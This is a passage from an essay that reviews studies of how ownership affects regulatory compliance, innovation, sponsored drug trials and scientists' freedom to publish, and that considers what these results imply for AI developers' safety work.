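*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared government-owned and private facilities that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and almost 90% of the water utilities.

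The study compares different facilities, not the same facility before and after a sale. It uses regression to estimate the gap between public and private facilities that are alike in other measured ways, including size, past violations, state, year, and the income and unemployment of the surrounding county.

Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking air pollution rules, and about 20% more likely to be among the most serious violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 29% more monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples on time. The 9% difference only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, while the other three pass easily. Some of the gaps are small in practice. The difference in health violations, for example, is about one extra violation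 per utility every 50 years.

Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the air pollution rules. Differences in other penalties were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Konisky and Teodoro think public managers have weaker reasons to comply with regulations. A fine on a city's water utility takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the utility. Public managers also need politicians to approve the higher prices that would pay for better equipment, whereas private companies can more easily pass the cost on to customers.

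But public facilities may also have harder jobs. A public hospital, for example, might have an older building in a poorer district, which county-level figures would only partly capture. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility with large emissions, the difference under the air pollution law was no longer significant. In an earlier study of water utilities, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance, though Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's detailed results broadly agree with theirs. Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, but they considered the available data inadequate for a full comparison.

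According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said privatisation could be a solution but was "not the only solution". He said governments could also give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply.

This evidence, too, is about action. If it carries over to AI, a government that passed an AI safety law might enforce it less strictly against its own laboratory than against a company, much as the Atomic Energy Commission was lenient with itself. But water utilities have rules that specify exactly which contaminants to test for and how often. The study measures whether an owner follows such rules, and an owner who follows them well might still do no research beyond what they require.

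### Companies that listed and companies that withdrew

Anthropic's listing was a different change, from private investors to the stock market. Comparing companies before and after they list can mislead, because many list just after a breakthrough and their next inventions would probably be less impressive anyway. To avoid this, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew.

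However, the companies that withdrew might have been weaker, so Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies, in the two months after each application. More companies withdrew when the index fell. The fall was outside their control and had little to do with the quality of their research, so it worked somewhat like a lottery.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of companies list if the market rises after they apply, but only 70% list if it falls. Over the next five years, other inventors cite the first group's patents 8.4 times each on average and the second group's 9.2 times. The groups were alike when they applied, and the only relevant difference is that an extra 20% of the first group listed. Those companies must account for the whole gap of 0.8 citations, so listing reduced their average by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four citations per patent. Economists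 call the market movement an instrumental variable.

Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, describes Bernstein's study of nearly 2,000 companies that applied to go public between 1985 and 2003, with almost 40,000 patents. Listing reduced citations per patent by about 40% over five years but did not change the number of patents. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. Newly listed companies also bought many more inventions from outside. Purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after listing, and were better than those the companies produced themselves.

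The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which Bernstein's 2011 draft put at 50%. As a check, Bernstein looked at market movements when companies were not deciding whether to list, and found they had no effect on later inventions. But the method measures the effect only on companies whose plans would change after two months of bad news. A company determined to list in any market might respond differently. *Going Public* (2015), in the Journal of Marketing Research, describes a partly similar pattern, in which companies innovate more after listing but take fewer risks and produce fewer breakthroughs.

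Bernstein found some evidence that managers of listed companies become more cautious because they worry about their careers. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors. Anthropic's founders control most of its general vote, which might protect its researchers in a similar way. Another possible explanation for the decline is that a listing gives companies enough money to sell what they have already invented, so they concentrate on that.

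Bernstein's study is relevant to which research a company funds. The closest parallel in AI would be a developer that publishes as many alignment papers after listing as before, but chooses more conventional topics closer to its products. Counting papers would miss this change. However, patent citations measure an invention's usefulness to other inventors, and a conventional piece of alignment research might prevent more harm than an original one. A listed developer could also buy methods from outside, as the companies in the study did, but only if someone else had paid to invent them.

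### Who pays for a drug trial

The best evidence on how a financial interest affects published results comes from medicine. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that compared trials of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published the review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It included 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

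Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the product worked, with a 95% range of 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The conclusions of sponsored papers were also only 0.83 times as likely as those of other papers to match the papers' own results. That estimate is weaker because it comes from only six papers and has a range of 0.70 to 0.98.

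Lundh and colleagues concluded that the design flaws covered by the usual checks could not explain the bias. A company can run a trial carefully but compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. A more innocent explanation is that companies may pay for expensive trials only when a drug already looks promising. Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the review can't fully separate these causes. Lundh and colleagues also couldn't combine the 19 papers on how large the drugs' benefits appeared, because the papers reported their data in different ways.

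This evidence is about publication, and it suggests some caution about an AI developer's tests of its own models. But the review compares manufacturers with other funders, not different kinds of manufacturer with each other. A nonprofit that sells access to its model also has a product to protect, and might report its tests just as favourably as a listed company. The best comparison would have the developer and an outsider each test the same model for the same danger repeatedly. Medicine has thousands of trials with comparable outcomes, but AI results are harder to compare because developers mostly choose their own tests.

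### The price of freedom to publish

Whether developers publish their research also depends on what their scientists will accept. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004), the study of biologists' job offers that Aghion and colleagues cite, compares the offers that each person received. Comparing different people would hide the trade-off between pay and freedom, because the best scientists tend to get more of both.

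In the working-paper version of the study, companies that let their staff publish paid 25% less on average. At that rate, a job that pays $150,000 with permission to publish would pay $200,000 without it. The pattern held when Stern left out university jobs, so it is not just a difference between universities and companies. But it depends heavily on comparing offers made to the same person.

*The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that they differed greatly in how much extra pay they would want to give up publishing, and some wanted none. Those who mainly wanted to advance knowledge asked for more than those who wanted papers to help their careers, and more able scientists also asked for more. A developer that restricts publication may therefore end up with fewer of the researchers who most want to share safety findings, even if it fills every post.

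Any employer can offer freedom to publish, so Stern's result gives nonprofits no special advantage. The saving on salaries is also small for a leading AI company. If 100 alignment researchers each earned $1 million a year after accepting a 25% discount for the freedom to publish, banning publication would raise their combined pay by about $33 million a year. OpenAI takes in that much revenue in about six hours. A few months' lead over a rival could easily be worth more, so researchers' preferences alone probably won't stop a developer from keeping a valuable method secret.

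### Results for and against private owners

Only the first three studies in the table compare one kind of owner with another.

| Study | Who did better | Measure | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausman | Owners who sold power at market prices, though others dispute the size of the effect | Reactor incidents | Action |
| Konisky and Teodoro | Companies, compared with government agencies | Compliance with environmental rules | Action |
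| Bernstein | Companies that stayed private, compared with those that listed | Quality of their own inventions | Funding |
| Lundh and colleagues | Other funders, compared with manufacturers | Balance of published results | Publication |
| Stern | No owner, since the employer's policy mattered | Pay and freedom to publish | Publication |

Profit-seeking owners did well where failures soon cost them money or were visible to inspectors. They did worse where outsiders could not easily judge the work, as Hart and colleagues' theory would suggest. A company could therefore be good at preventing outages but bad at reporting unwelcome test results.

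### Conditions for applying the results to AI

The two studies whose results favour private owners use measures of safety that are hard to fake. An operator can't hide an unplanned shutdown, because meters record the power the reactor sends to the grid. Some AI incidents are similarly visible, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. But alignment has no agreed measure, so a study of incidents would cover only part of it.

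The results for reactors and water utilities also depend on a regulator with real powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the states can fine a polluter. AI developers in the United States have mostly made voluntary commitments. Without a credible threat of closure, a developer might respond to competition by cutting safety work that a reactor owner would have kept. Weak regulation could also make private and state developers look more alike than private and public water utilities do, because neither would have penalties to fear.

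The hardest condition to meet is a large number of similar organisations. Hausman had 22 years of data on unplanned shutdowns at 103 reactors, yet could not distinguish a 17% fall from no change. With ten AI developers and the same amount of information about each, the margin of error would be about three times as wide. A change of owner would then have to cut incidents by more than half for the effect to be detectable.

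More data on each AI developer could partly make up for this. The average reactor had less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year, whereas a developer can run hundreds of thousands of tests. Each developer could then be measured much more precisely, but there would still be only a handful to compare.
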